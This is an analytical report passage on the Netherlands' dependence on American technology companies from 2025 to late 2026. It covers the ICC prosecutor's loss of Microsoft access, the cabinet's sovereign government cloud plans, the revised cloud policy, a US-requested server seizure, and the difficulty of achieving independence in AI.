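Much of this dispute can be tested. If the largest technology companies gained market share after a new law in Europe but not in comparable countries without one, the law probably helped them. If they gained everywhere, economies of scale are the likelier cause. Researchers who want to know whether fines work would have to look at what a company did afterwards, not at the size of the fine. The claim that the state cannot leave its suppliers could be tested with a trial. Passchier suggested to the senators that the country switch Microsoft off for a day to see what still worked, and he expected that almost nothing would. Schaake asked for something more basic, an overview of who depends on whom, because even the Netherlands' annual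 spending on cloud computing is hard to find out.

### Dutch dependence from 2025 to late 2026

Van Eeden, Karstens and colleagues recall in *Achter de macht van big tech* (2025) that the debate was still fairly calm when the Rathenau Instituut began considering the subject about three years earlier. By mid-2025 they were comparing it to a whirlwind. Donald Trump had returned to the White House, with the heads of large technology companies in the front row at his inauguration, and the Dutch now worried not only about what the companies might do but also about what the American government might make them do.

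An incident at the International Criminal Court in The Hague illustrated the worry. In May 2025 the MPs Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025), in *De groeiende afhankelijkheid van Amerikaanse techgiganten*, asked ministers about the court's chief prosecutor, who had lost access to Microsoft services on the orders of the American government. Three days later, Passchier told the senators that the prosecutor could no longer do his job. Microsoft has denied that it cut off the court as a whole, but even by its account the prosecutor lost access to his e-mail because of American sanctions.

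In *Position Paper Bert Hubert voor het rondetafelgesprek van 13 februari 2025*, Hubert (2025) reminded the lower house of two older precedents: British officials censored Dutch telegrams during the Boer War of 1899–1902, and British cable censorship hampered the Dutch government's contact with the Dutch East Indies in 1916. The Netherlands eventually built its own long-wave transmitter, Radio Kootwijk, which opened in 1923, more than four years after the First World War ended.

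In July 2026 the cabinet chose to create a new government cloud, separate from existing systems and built on open-source software. *Kabinet kiest voor maximale digitale soevereiniteit* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the first applications were due by the end of the year. The cloud would be subject only to EU law and have no critical dependence on countries outside the EU. Gartner, an American consultancy, had recommended this option, the most far-reaching one. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, had not yet settled how to pay for it and warned that the move would take longer without money for the start-up costs.

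A revised cloud policy covers existing systems, and Sanders (2026) calls it very noncommittal in *Rijk scherpt cloudbeleid aan*. Ministries that use public clouds must keep their data within the European Economic Area, encrypt it unless it is public, and write a detailed plan for leaving the supplier. They have four years to comply, or longer if a contract runs past that, and get no extra money. The exit plans could be the most useful part because they would show how long leaving takes. The location rule protects data less than it seems to, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and encryption helps only if the supplier does not hold the key.

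Other decisions that year went the other way. Computable's *Digitale soevereiniteit blijft loze belofte* (2026) ("Digital sovereignty remains an empty promise") reported that the tax authority kept the American company Fast Enterprises as the builder of its new VAT system, which will process about €80 billion a year with software whose code is not public. On budget day in September, when Dutch politicians traditionally wear striking hats, Kathmann wore one in the shape of a cloud to hurry the cabinet along, according to Hartholt (2026), in *Prinsjesdag*. Two weeks later Monterie (2026), in *Zonder budget dreigt Nederlandse Digitale Dienst papieren tijger te worden*, reported that there was almost no money for the new digital service meant to make the state less dependent on outside suppliers. The Dutch government made these choices freely and spent its money on other things, which counts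 against the strongest versions of Passchier's argument.

Using a European supplier does not always keep data from the United States. On 13 October Amsterdam police seized an Italian internet provider's server at the request of the United States, and the Americans received a copy of its contents. The trade association Dutch Cloud Community (2026) protested that no court seemed to have reviewed the request. Its members would gain from a move away from American suppliers, but this case does not support their argument for one, since the Americans obtained a European provider's data through the Dutch police. According to Hartholt (2026), in *VNG en provincies vrezen gaten in Europese eisen voor soevereine cloud*, municipalities and provinces want stricter requirements in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and doubt that more data centres in Europe will by themselves bring more autonomy.

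Official analysts now share much of the concern. Hartholt (2026), in *Cyberaanvallen en afhankelijkheid Big Tech bedreigen nationale veiligheid*, reports that a national risk analysis published in October 2026 ranks an attack on a cloud company among the scenarios that are both likely and very damaging. Both Dutch intelligence services contributed to the analysis. The analysts call European public alternatives a strategic necessity. The research firm Forrester is more cautious. Visterin (2026), in *Europa wil minder Amerikaanse tech, maar blijft afhankelijk*, reports that Forrester expects "selective" independence in 2027 and thinks a complete break with American technology is not yet an option.

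AI will be harder to replace than e-mail. The government can control where its data goes by running an openly available model in its own data centre, but it would still depend on whoever trained the model and made the chips. Passchier doubted that new AI companies could stay independent. He noted that OpenAI had needed $10 billion from Microsoft, and wrongly claimed that the French company Mistral had also survived only by letting Microsoft take it over in part. Microsoft had invested about €15 million in Mistral, which was already worth some €2 billion, and in September 2025 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder. The MP Dassen complains in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* that politicians treat AI as just another promising innovation while it washes over the country like a tsunami.
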